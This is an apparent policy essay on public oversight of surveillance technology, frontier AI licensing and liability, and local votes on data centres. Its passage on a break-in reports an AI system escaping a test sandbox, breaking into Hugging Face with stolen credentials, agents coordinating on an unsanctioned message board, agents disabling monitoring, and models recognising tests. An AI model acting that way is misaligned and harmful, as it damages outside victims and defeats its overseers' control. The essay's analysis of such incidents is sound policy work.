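The campaign won an ordinance in 2021. City departments that want to buy surveillance technology must now publish a report on it at least 14 days before the hearings, and the council has to vote. But the ordinance allows unapproved technology in "exigent circumstances" without defining them, according to BridgeDetroit's *Detroiters get oversight of surveillance technology but is it enough*. Petty predicted that the police would define the term themselves and keep extending the exception in private. About two years later, BridgeDetroit reported that police surveillance tools had multiplied and that the law had "largely failed to create oversight".

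The police also broke the ordinance's reporting rule. In 2022 the council approved two contracts for ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that locates gunfire. The police did not post the required report until 28 September, a day after the council had approved the first contract. In *Eagan v City of Detroit*, the Michigan Court of Appeals ruled that the city had repeatedly violated the ordinance (Swartzle, 2025).

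The residents who sued got little from their victory. BridgeDetroit reported that the court thought it "not at all clear there is any remedy" and left the question to a lower court. By then the $7 million contract to expand the system was almost three years old and had less than nine months to run. In June 2026 the police were seeking another nine months for $2 million, according to Michigan Public's *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter* (2026). If a violation has no remedy, S is zero in the inequality C < pS + R, and the city risks only its reputation, as it would if it ignored a duty to respond.

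### Oakland's four conditions

Oakland's rules also came out of a protest. In 2013 the city quietly planned to connect more than 700 cameras, licence plate readers and other sensors to one surveillance centre. Opponents forced the council to confine the project to the port and airport. The council created a permanent Privacy Advisory Commission with nine volunteer members in 2016 and passed a surveillance ordinance in 2018.

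Pandey and Saxena attribute Oakland's partial success to four conditions:

- The law provides for refusal before any particular consultation begins.
- The body that reviews a proposal is independent of the institution that wants to act.
- The institution has to justify its plan, so opponents do not have to prove it harmful.
- The institution has to account for its use of the technology every year.

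Under Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021), staff must give the commission a report on the technology's effects and a policy for its use. If the commission makes no recommendation within 90 days, staff can go to the council without one, but they cannot buy anything new until the council approves. The council must also find that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well. The ordinance bans facial recognition and predictive policing outright.

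Detroit's ordinance meets three of the conditions on paper. It requires a council vote, a finding that benefits outweigh costs and, according to the City of Detroit's *Community Input Over Government Surveillance* (2024), yearly reports. The two laws differ more in their details.

| | Oakland | Detroit |
|---|---|---|
| Review before the council votes | An independent commission | Council committees and public hearings |
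| Emergency exception | Danger of death or serious injury, or of losing evidence about it; equipment normally goes back within seven days | Undefined |
| Who can sue | Anyone | Residents whom the technology affects more than others |
| Remedy | Court orders, legal fees and at least $1,000 for each person unlawfully surveilled | Unclear |

Oakland's exception leaves a loophole because it also covers events that attract 10,000 people or more. But the city could face large penalties. If 2,250 people each won the $1,000 minimum, it would owe $2.25 million, as much as it agreed in 2025 to pay for a two-year camera contract.

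The commission had some clear successes. At its second meeting, police publicly explained for the first time their use of devices that imitate phone masts to locate people. They had owned the devices since 2006. The commission drafted a policy requiring warrants for the devices, and the council adopted it. The commission also uncovered an agreement with federal immigration officers, which the council later ended.

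### How compliance failed

The commission had much more trouble with licence plate readers. The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021) reports that its chair, Brian Hofer, had sought records since 2019 on how the police used the readers and who could see the data. The police told Hofer to file a public records request, like any other resident, and then did not supply everything.

In February 2021 the commission recommended suspending the readers for two years. Instead, a council committee told the police to produce the documents. Some arrived in August and showed that the FBI had unrestricted access to the scans. The police also admitted that they had kept data for two years, although their policy set a limit of six months, and that they had never completed audits for 2016, 2017 or 2018. Hofer sued the city in September.

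Oakland's commissioners had no lawyer or investigator, and the only city official assigned to help them had other duties. Seattle's privacy programme had 18 people, three of whom worked full-time on its surveillance law. Hofer doubted that Oakland's model could "work at all without an inspector general". Oakland's chief privacy officer, Joe Devries, blamed misunderstandings and did not think the police were deliberately obstructing the commission.

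Whatever the motive, delay did the police little harm. They had owned the readers before the ordinance took effect, and it let them keep using existing equipment until the council voted on a policy. Missing documents delay a department's new purchases, but they also delay efforts to stop it from using equipment it already has.

The commission also has no power to refuse anything. In October 2025 it voted 4–2 against a police plan for 290 plate-reading cameras from Flock Safety, 40 other cameras and a connection to privately owned ones. A council committee then split 2–2. Another committee sent the plan to the full council, which heard 145 speakers and approved it 7–1, as Piedmont Exedra reported. The opposition led councillors to add stricter limits on data sharing and five independent audits.

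Despite the council's approval, the city had still not signed the contract in August 2026, and nobody seemed to know why, according to the writer of the *Oakland Observer*, a local newsletter, in Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026). The existing cameras were still running, perhaps under an agreement with the state highway patrol, but the additions had not appeared.

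Yearly review has produced information but few refusals. Thanks to the ordinance, residents have a report showing that the police captured about 638 million licence plates in 2025, or 1.7 million a day. Draft minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) show that the five members present in June 2026 unanimously endorsed that report and five others, and found each time that civil liberties were safe. The minutes record no discussion of four of the six reports. The next meeting's agenda included allegations that two regional intelligence networks had gained unauthorised access to the camera data.

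### What the study can support

Oakland's history fits Pandey and Saxena's claim about outside authority better than their claim about filtering. They write that demands that would constrain an institution are absent from every official record. But Oakland's commission, an official body, formally recommended a suspension in 2021 and voted against the camera plan in 2025. Officials knew what the commission wanted and overruled it, which a veto would have prevented but better records would not.

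The evidence from the other two cities also has gaps. Pandey and Saxena meant to include one document produced by the community in each case but list none for Allegheny, so they rely on outside research for the families' views. Their source for the exchange between Petty and Tate is a report by the radio station WDET, which is good evidence of how a councillor answered a critic, but not of how the city's records treated the criticism. They also say that Oakland's organisers saw the emergency exception as a way around the law, but the criticism they quote is Petty's, about Detroit.

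This coding depends heavily on judgement, especially in deciding what a document has left out. Both researchers coded all 22 documents and settled disagreements by discussion, but they do not report how often they disagreed. They suggest that future work test the method with more coders and publish the rate of disagreement.

The four conditions come from a single city. Oakland differs from Detroit in having an independent commission, a defined emergency and a right to sue, so the comparison cannot show which of these matters most. Pandey and Saxena say their argument would be refuted by a well-designed process that gave a community real control over a public AI system without any outside legal authority. They found no such process in the literature they reviewed.

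Every institution in the study is also a public agency. A city council can order its police to stop using a camera because both belong to the same government. A legislature that wanted to give a private developer a similar order would have to justify interfering with a business the government doesn't own. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that AI creates no new coercion and is coercive only in areas that already were, such as the courts. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies can no longer opt out of AI, because medicine, finance and the courts have built it into their work. Their reply is strongest for systems already in wide use, so the case for public control over a training run has to rest more on what the resulting model might do.

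### Approving a training run

A law could prohibit developers from starting a training run above a certain size until a public body had approved it. The California, New York and European rules on internal models do not go this far.

Legislators could write such a refusal into law, but they would have to tie it to something known before training begins, such as the planned amount of computation. A developer might then argue that the rule doesn't apply to it. Detroit made a similar argument when it said its ShotSpotter contracts needed no new approval because the city already had the technology. It lost because nobody had approved the original purchase under the ordinance. A developer could describe a new run as further training of an existing model, or split it into several smaller runs. Counting all the computation that went into a model would make both tactics harder.

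A later legislature could also loosen the rule. Bultman (2026) reports in *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* that San Francisco's supervisors were due to consider a large bill in July 2026 containing a provision to reduce oversight of surveillance technology.

An independent body is also feasible, though getting access would be harder than funding it. A staff of 100 at $300,000 each would cost $30 million a year, or 0.06% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. But Oakland's police kept their phone-tracking devices out of public view for ten years, and a training run is at least as easy to hide. Where a developer rents its chips, the chips' owner could confirm how much computation the developer used. Google and Meta own their chips, so inspectors would need a right to see the companies' own logs.

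The law could require the developer to justify the run, but it is unclear what would count as a justification. Oakland's council can ask how a camera system performed in other cities, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The developer could offer only forecasts, results from earlier models, and plans for security and internal use. Requiring proof of safety would block nearly every run, but if the law required only a plausible plan, few developers would fail to produce one. Detroit's ordinance set no standard for the quality of a report, and the court accepted the police's brief answers as adequate.

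Much of this evidence would also be commercially secret. Oakland publishes its reports before the council's hearing so that residents can challenge them. A citizens' panel could read a developer's plans in confidence, as jurors sometimes hear sensitive evidence, but everyone else would have to trust the panel.

Yearly review would be too slow, because a training run can finish within months. The deliberative body would need to check progress at fixed stages, and again before the company used the model internally. But stopping a run becomes more expensive for the developer as it proceeds. Suppose, with invented figures and ignoring effects on reputation, that a run costs $2 billion and the finished model will earn $3 billion. Blocking the run before it starts would lose the developer $1 billion in expected profit, while stopping it just before it finishes would lose the full $3 billion, because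 the $2 billion would already be spent.

| When the body refuses | Still to spend | Developer's loss from obeying | Expected penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run starts | $2 billion | $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| After three-quarters of the spending | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion | More than $2.5 billion |

The deliberative body would know least about the model at the start of a training run, when refusal would be easiest to enforce. Checks later in the run would give it better evidence, but the penalty for ignoring them would have to rise as the run went on.

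## Licensing and legal duties for frontier developers

Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have mostly required frontier developers to disclose what they are doing. They could also make developers liable for the harm they cause, or require approval for some kinds of work.

| Instrument | When it acts | Who can refuse | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Before or during the work | Nobody | The work goes ahead |
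| Liability | Usually after harm | A court, once somebody sues | The work goes ahead |
| Blocking power | Before the work, if the regulator acts in time | The regulator | The work goes ahead |
| Licence | Before the work | The licensing body | The work stays illegal |

A slow or understaffed regulator helps a developer that can proceed until it is blocked, but delays one that needs a licence first. A developer that needs a licence therefore has a reason to hand over its documents quickly. Oakland's ordinance gave the police the same reason when they wanted new equipment, but not for equipment they already owned.

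The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with rules set in advance in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). The choice depends partly on who knows more about the risk and on whether the company could pay for the worst outcome. An AI developer knows far more about its model than a regulator does, which favours liability. But no company could compensate the victims of a large enough disaster, which favours rules, because the threat of damages alone would not make it careful enough.

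### What binds developers now

The three main laws apply to models trained with more than a certain number of operations, meaning individual arithmetic steps.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue |
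| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it, report serious incidents | Publish a safety plan and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Much the same, with 72 hours to report |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
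| Place for the public | Civil society groups helped draft the code of practice | Anyone can report a critical incident | Comments on proposed rules |

The European Commission comes closest to having the power to refuse, because it can require a developer to restrict a model's availability on the European market, or to withdraw or recall it. It cannot stop the developer from training the same model in Texas and using it there.

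The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

None of these laws gives a citizens' assembly a say in whether a model goes ahead. California's emergency services office must review incident reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. In Europe, a panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model, but ordinary citizens have no equivalent power.

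The American fines are tiny compared with a frontier developer's revenue. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, about $185 million a day, the company takes in $1 million in about eight minutes and $3 million in about 23.

The AI Act caps the European fine at 3% of revenue from the previous financial year, so the maximum can be small relative to a fast-growing company's current revenue. Anthropic took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If the whole of 2025 had run at that rate, the maximum fine in 2026 would be about $168 million. That is less than a day's revenue at the rate of the quarter described above, which was about twelve times higher and would bring in $68 billion over a year. A fine of 3% of that $68 billion would be about $2 billion, or eleven days' revenue.

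Fines per violation can still add up. Taiwan's threat to fine Meta worked, even though the sum per violation was far smaller than California's maximum, because the company had thousands of offending advertisements. A training run is a single act, however, and if delaying it would cost $2 billion, as in the earlier invented example, a court would have to find about 2,000 separate violations before California's fines matched that cost.

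### The Hugging Face break-in

Liability has no such fixed maximum. Its first big test is California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI's system escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment in July and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers. METR, which investigated the incident, found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

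On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face hack. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), and Bonta described it as one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He argues that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance and that its safety promises deceived people. He wants a judge to order the company to change those practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

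The break-in happened during an internal evaluation, so the state did not have to wait for OpenAI to sell anything. Liability can therefore cover internal work that market bans miss, but only if that work causes harm that somebody notices. Hugging Face was an outside victim with its own security staff, whereas damage confined to a developer's own systems might never be discovered.

Much of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI. Boone writes that Bonta cites the company's October report that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Disclosure helped the state build a case, but it also gave other developers a reason to disclose less, which is an argument for making such reports compulsory.

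Under California law, a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it has injured them in some special way. Hugging Face might qualify, but most Californians would have to rely on the attorney general they elect to sue.

The accusation of deception could matter more to people who run deliberative processes. If courts accept that developers can be liable for misleading safety promises, a developer that promised to adopt an assembly's decision and then ignored it might face a similar claim. The promise would then raise pS as well as R in the inequality C < pS + R. Nobody has tested this, and a company could avoid such a claim by promising only to listen.

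Lawsuits are also slow. Bonta sued 118 days after OpenAI announced the break-in, and a final judgment could take years. But if he wins the order he wants, it could govern OpenAI's future tests, and the court would then do some of a licensing body's work for that one company.

### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to be able to act before harm occurs. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation on risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, AI that improves itself, and the pace of frontier development. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

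Under the plan described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), a company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test the models. The government could then block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article on the plan, adds that it would set capability thresholds, beyond which a company could not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

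Most of this would give the government the power to block a developer. The testers would need a licence, but a developer could go ahead unless the government objected or the model crossed a threshold. The arrangement would still cover training and internal use, which existing laws leave to the developer.

Amodei also proposes a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he recommends 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

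The inequality would predict the difference between 14 days and 60. Anthropic loses business to rivals if it waits alone, but a law for the whole industry would prevent that loss, so the company can support a long wait for everyone while choosing a short one for itself. Amodei says nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single company's defection could put the public at risk.

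Neither Stanton nor Parekh describes a role for citizens in these decisions. But Amodei wants blocking decisions to follow a "well-defined administrative process", and Congress could add a hearing or a citizens' panel to that process.

Licensing proposals predate this plan. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license developers of powerful general-purpose models. Their 2025 bill would have required developers to submit advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, and would have fined violators at least $1 million a day. The minimum fine would be about half a percent of Anthropic's recent daily revenue.

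Congress has since produced more drafts. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a 269-page House draft from June that would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies as well as a power to block unsafe models. Both drafts would also override some state laws. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but one of the academics Stanton interviewed expects President Trump to veto any regulation they pass.

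All these plans assume that a regulator can test whether a model is safe. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six systems of AI oversight and finds that such testing works well for medical devices. By early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration, which can order recalls, had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI. Most were narrow systems whose performance its reviewers could assess, and none used generative AI. Frontier models are harder to examine because recent ones can recognise a test and change their behaviour, so a licence based on a test the model can recognise would be weak evidence of safety. Rost made the ratings alone and cannot say whether oversight of powerful AI is weaker because of the technology or because the institutions responsible for it are newer.

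### Which models would need a licence

Planned compute is the obvious trigger for approval before training, and the existing laws already use compute thresholds to decide which models they cover.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If California counts operations the same way, SB 53's compute threshold excludes these models from its definition of a frontier model.

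The threshold is also low compared with the compute that developers now have. One H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and might achieve 40% of that in training. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million of these chips in December 2025. Together, they could perform 10^26 operations in a single training run of about two and a half days. Anthropic had enough hardware to cross the threshold many times, but it did not need to for most of its models.

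Better training methods make a fixed compute threshold weaker every year. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A model that first took 10^26 operations to train would take about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later, which is below even the European threshold.

If legislators lowered the threshold, it would cover a growing number of ordinary models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. It also forecasts that a moving threshold, covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would capture about 14 to 16 models a year. A citizens' panel could plausibly hold a hearing on each of those, at a little more than one a month, but it could not hold hundreds. A moving threshold would still miss a very capable model trained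 with little compute.

Another approach is to set the limit by capability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, does this in *How to pace the US frontier*, which defines pacing as controlling when a country's developers reach a specified level of capability. Such a limit is closer to what people worry about, but a developer can measure a model's capabilities only once there is a model to test. The limit therefore works better as a condition for internal use or release than for starting a training run.

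Legislators could instead license the company. For example, any firm with more than 100,000 H100 equivalents for AI development would need a licence, and the licence conditions would apply to all its frontier models, however little compute each one took. That threshold is only illustrative, and all five developers in Epoch AI's estimates would be far above it. Such a rule would be harder to escape through efficient training, but it would miss a small company that made a breakthrough with little hardware.

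### Whether the industry would control the licence

Some opponents think Amodei's plan would protect Anthropic from competition. This is usually called regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business and never approved a new major carrier in 40 years, despite receiving 79 applications between 1950 and 1974.

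People who disagree about regulation share this suspicion. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued in September that AI companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. Noah (2026), by contrast, supports regulation in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

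Amodei's reason for a law is that a company cannot slow down its competitors, though Sacks is right that it can slow itself down.

The airline example also counts less against an AI licence limited to safety, which would give incumbents fewer grounds for keeping others out. The board had to decide whether a new airline served "public convenience and necessity", so established airlines could argue that the market already had enough carriers. A different agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, certifies aircraft as safe without considering whether more are needed. Amodei's plan would also exempt companies well behind the frontier, although a challenger would bear the full cost of compliance just as it caught up.

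Incumbents could still influence the tests. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died when two of the aircraft crashed. AI regulators would be tempted to delegate in the same way, because few people outside the large developers know how to evaluate a frontier model.

One Project believes that citizens chosen by lot would be harder to capture because they have no donors to please. A developer could still try to shape the evidence these citizens hear, which they would rely on more than a professional regulator would.

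### Public intervenors in older licensing systems

Broadcasting is One Project's main example of failed licensing. American broadcasters had to serve the public interest in return for using the airwaves, but industry lobbying greatly weakened their obligations over several decades. Still, the licence gave organised citizens real power for a time.

In 1964 the United Church of Christ and Black residents of Jackson, Mississippi, asked the Federal Communications Commission not to renew the licence of WLBT, a television station that promoted segregation. About 45% of the people in its main service area were Black. The commission ruled that members of the public had no standing to intervene and renewed the licence for a year. In 1966 a federal appeals court gave responsible representatives of the audience a right to take part in renewal proceedings. The commission held a hearing and renewed the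 licence again. In 1969 the court overturned that decision too, and the owner eventually lost the station.

Legal standing alone did not achieve this. The church also had lawyers, volunteers who had recorded what the station broadcast, and a court willing to overrule the regulator twice.

Other groups found they could bargain without winning a case. In 1969 the station KTAL in Texarkana agreed to change its programming and hiring, and local groups dropped their objection to its licence. A contested renewal could lead to years of legal fees for a station and, in the worst case, the loss of its business. In the inequality, even a small p mattered because S was so large.

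An objector can also abuse this power by demanding money to withdraw the objection. The commission later limited such payments to the objector's legitimate expenses. Congress weakened challenges more in 1996 by lengthening licences to eight years and barring the commission from comparing a station with rival applicants at renewal.

Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because the public's main concern is a rare disaster. Anyone whose interests a plant may affect can ask for a hearing, and a board that normally includes technical experts decides disputed points. These hearings have seldom stopped a plant. A board first refused an operating licence in January 1984, for the Byron plant in Illinois, but the plant got its licence later that year after further hearings.

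Opponents of the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island succeeded by other means. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, new rules required emergency plans, which normally needed local government's help. Suffolk County concluded in 1983 that safe evacuation was impossible and refused to take part. The federal regulator granted a full licence in 1989 despite the refusal, but by then the owner had agreed with New York State to close the plant, which had cost more than $5 billion and never entered commercial service. The county had more leverage than an ordinary intervenor because it could withhold help the plant needed for emergency planning.

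Congress and the regulator have since allowed a single licence for building and running a reactor, with the main public hearing held before construction. Such an early hearing is tolerable for a reactor because inspectors can later compare the finished plant with the approved design, but nobody can write a comparable design for what a model will be able to do.

### Where a citizen body could join in

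A citizen body could take part in an AI licensing system by setting risk limits, objecting to particular licences or starting a review.

One Project prefers the first of these. Citizens' assemblies would decide which risks are unacceptable, and a technical body answerable to them would turn their decisions into enforceable standards. The US nuclear regulator made a decision of this kind in 1986, when it set a goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. That risk was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the goal allowed about one extra death a year for every two million people. Choosing 0.1% over 1% or 0.01% takes no engineering knowledge, and an assembly could do it as well as anyone.

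Engineers can estimate whether a reactor meets such a goal because they know how pumps and valves fail, but nobody can estimate the risk from a frontier model with similar confidence. An assembly would therefore have to set limits that evaluators can check, such as a ban on internal use of a model that has broken out of its test environment. The more technical these limits are, the more the assembly would depend on experts to explain what they achieve.

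If only affected people have standing to object to a license, the law must define who is affected. American nuclear regulators usually presume that people within 50 miles of a proposed plant have enough at stake to intervene. A dangerous model could harm people anywhere, but letting everyone on Earth object would be unworkable. The law could instead give standing to one permanent panel, chosen by lot, to argue on the public's behalf. The panel would need its own lawyers and evaluators. Congress has barred the nuclear regulator from paying intervenors' expenses, but California makes utilities compensate groups that contribute substantially to hearings on electricity prices. A levy on developers could similarly fund the panel.

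The simplest addition would be to give a citizens' panel the right to start a review. The European Union's scientific panel can already send alerts about dangerous models. Legislators could give a citizens' panel the same right, and perhaps require the regulator to investigate. The effect would depend on whether the developer had to stop work during the investigation. If work could continue, the developer could finish a training run of a few months before the investigation ended. If it had to stop, the panel could impose an expensive delay just by raising a concern, so the law would need to say how much evidence the panel must have and how long the work can stay on hold.

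## Local votes over land, electricity and water for data centres

Residents of American towns can already delay the data centres where companies train and run their models, because local governments decide what may be built on a piece of land. A citizens' panel with the power to delay a training run is still only a proposal. A data centre also needs a connection to the electricity grid, usually a supply of water, and often a tax agreement. This dependence is the clearest exception to the critics' claim that compute holders do not need the public's cooperation.

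### What a data centre needs

*Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026) estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much electricity as 81,000 average American homes. The largest data centres can use about 5 million gallons of water a day, as much as a town of 10,000 to 50,000 people. Some AI sites need far more than 100 megawatts. Nexus Hubbard, a 6,400-megawatt site in Texas meant mostly to serve Anthropic, would use as much electricity as 5.2 million homes if it ran at full power all year.

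In return, a community gets tax revenue and some jobs. Data centres brought Loudoun County in Virginia an estimated $733 million in tax revenue in the 2023 fiscal year. Most of the jobs are temporary. Studies that Scott cites found 12 to 30 construction jobs for every permanent one. Many governments also give up part of the revenue to attract the projects. Thirty-six states have subsidies specifically for data centres, and only 11 disclose which companies benefit.

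### Where a community can refuse

A project usually needs several approvals, and a refusal at any of them can delay or end it.

| What the developer needs | Who usually decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Land inside the city limits | City council | Trenton, Ohio, planned to annex 600 acres for an Amazon project until voters passed a ban |
| Zoning that allows data centres | Council, sometimes voters | Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, rejected four rezonings |
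| An approved site plan and a zoning permit | Planning officials and a commission | Lordstown, Ohio, stopped reviewing a plan |
| Electricity | The utility and state regulators | A utility wants $587 million in advance from developers in Joliet, Illinois |
| Air and stormwater permits | State regulator | Texas paused these permits in September 2026 |
| Tax breaks | Council, state or voters | Perry, Ohio, now requires financial guarantees in return |

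Residents have little chance to refuse a data centre where the zoning code allows it "by right", which means that officials must approve any plan that meets the written rules. Palm Coast, Florida, moved to end by-right approval in June. According to FlaglerLive's *Palm Coast City Council Fast-Tracks Restrictions and Supermajority Requirements* (2026), new data centres there would need approval from a supermajority of the council.

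Whether a village can refuse a data centre often depends on timing. In October 2025 a developer sent Lordstown its draft plan for four data centres, and the village replied the next day that a ban was pending. The council passed the ban two weeks later and later changed it to a moratorium. The developer argued that the village had to apply the law in force when the plan arrived. Court News Ohio's *Village Can Reject Data Center Construction Application After Moratorium Imposed* (2026) reports that the Ohio Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument because the company had not completed the steps required to apply for a zoning permit.

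In Trenton, the developer was much further along when residents voted. The city gave the property company Prologis a zoning certificate in December 2025 for a 250-megawatt data centre, reportedly linked to Amazon. In November 2026, about 80% of voters supported a charter amendment banning data centres above 25 megawatts. Prologis sued nine days later. Giella (2026), in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*, reports the company's claims that it has already spent more than $42 million and that Ohio law protects its existing approvals. Knobel (2026), in *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions*, reported that construction was continuing.

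On 12 November, the planning commission in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, approved a data centre 5–0 despite residents' objections, because the developers had applied before the city tightened its zoning in October. The commission did not claim the power to apply the new rules to an older application. A community therefore has most power before a developer holds permits, when residents are least likely to have heard of the project.

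### The votes of 3 November 2026

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. They voted against data centres in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), a count for the election website Ballotpedia. Some measures proposed restricting data centres and others proposed supporting or permitting one, so voters opposed to data centres had to vote yes on some measures and no on others.

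| Measure | Number | Result | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full or partial ban | 17 | Approved | Yes |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved | Yes |
| New zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved | Yes |
| Rezoning, permission or negotiating terms for particular sites | 6 | Rejected | Yes |
| Statement opposing data centres | 2 | Approved | No |
| Statement supporting data centres | 7 | Rejected | No |
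| Extra review of large projects in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Rejected | Yes |

Harwood was the exception, because voters there turned down a restriction. Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes.

*Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) notes that 31 of the 38 measures Ballotpedia had counted by September qualified through citizens' petitions. To qualify a measure, campaigners had to find volunteers, collect signatures and meet legal deadlines, so they already had an organisation that could defend the result, which members of a citizens' assembly seldom have.

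Edgewater, Florida, passed one of the firmest bans. Its council unanimously banned AI data centres in September, and in November voters wrote a ban into the city charter. A council can normally repeal its own ordinance, but changing a charter takes another public vote. The ban is not known to have affected any compute holder so far, since the council acted to keep large projects out before companies sought to build them (FOX 35 Orlando, *Edgewater approves ban on AI data centers as Orange County weighs moratorium*, 2026).

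In Joliet, where a large project was at issue, nearly 80% of voters said the council should not approve data centres for AI. The vote was only advisory, so the council can ignore it. A dispute over money may matter more. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) links to a report that the developers are refusing to pay $587 million in advance to ComEd, the local electricity utility. The payment is meant to keep the project's costs off other customers' bills, and the two sides are now in federal court. If the developers lose, they will have to pay or risk losing their power supply.

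An advisory vote can still strengthen officials who already want to act. In May, Bloomington, Illinois, imposed a six-month pause on large data centres. In November, 77.5% of voters supported a moratorium, and the city has drafted rules for developers. As with Taiwan's assembly on online platforms, the public's view was close to what the government was already doing.

### When officials resist

A binding vote does not always settle the matter, because officials may have to carry it out. Residents of Sprigg Township in Ohio voted on 3 November to give the township zoning powers. Four weeks later, they asked its trustees to use those powers to impose a moratorium on data centres, and the trustees declined (DeLancey, 2026, *Adams County data center moratorium hits trustee roadblock during raucus meeting*).

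Nissley (2026), in *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer’s challenge*, reports that residents have asked to join the lawsuit over the ban because they believe the city and the developer, Prologis, "actually share a common goal". The city says it will defend the ban, but it also approved the project. If the judge lets the residents join, the city and Prologis could not settle the case without the residents at least being heard.

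In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000, Meta plans a $1 billion data centre that could draw up to 1.4 gigawatts. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that residents recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it. On the same day, they approved a measure against data centres. *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners* (Ali, 2026) describes the measure as a prohibition, but before the vote, *Special election in Piqua to address Meta data center and council recalls* (WHIO, 2026) described it as a limit on size.

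The officials lost their jobs in the recall, which affected Meta only indirectly. But Meta needs officials who will approve its plans, and others in the region have now seen that they could lose their jobs for doing so. By early December, residents of Union, also in Ohio, were collecting signatures to recall more than one of their leaders over a data centre.

### The Texas moratorium

Texas has tried a pause on a much larger scale. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, signed a law in 2015 giving large data centres a 20-year exemption from sales tax. As rural opposition to data centres grew during his re-election campaign, he ordered audits of their power and water use. On 21 September 2026 he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres until the audits were complete.

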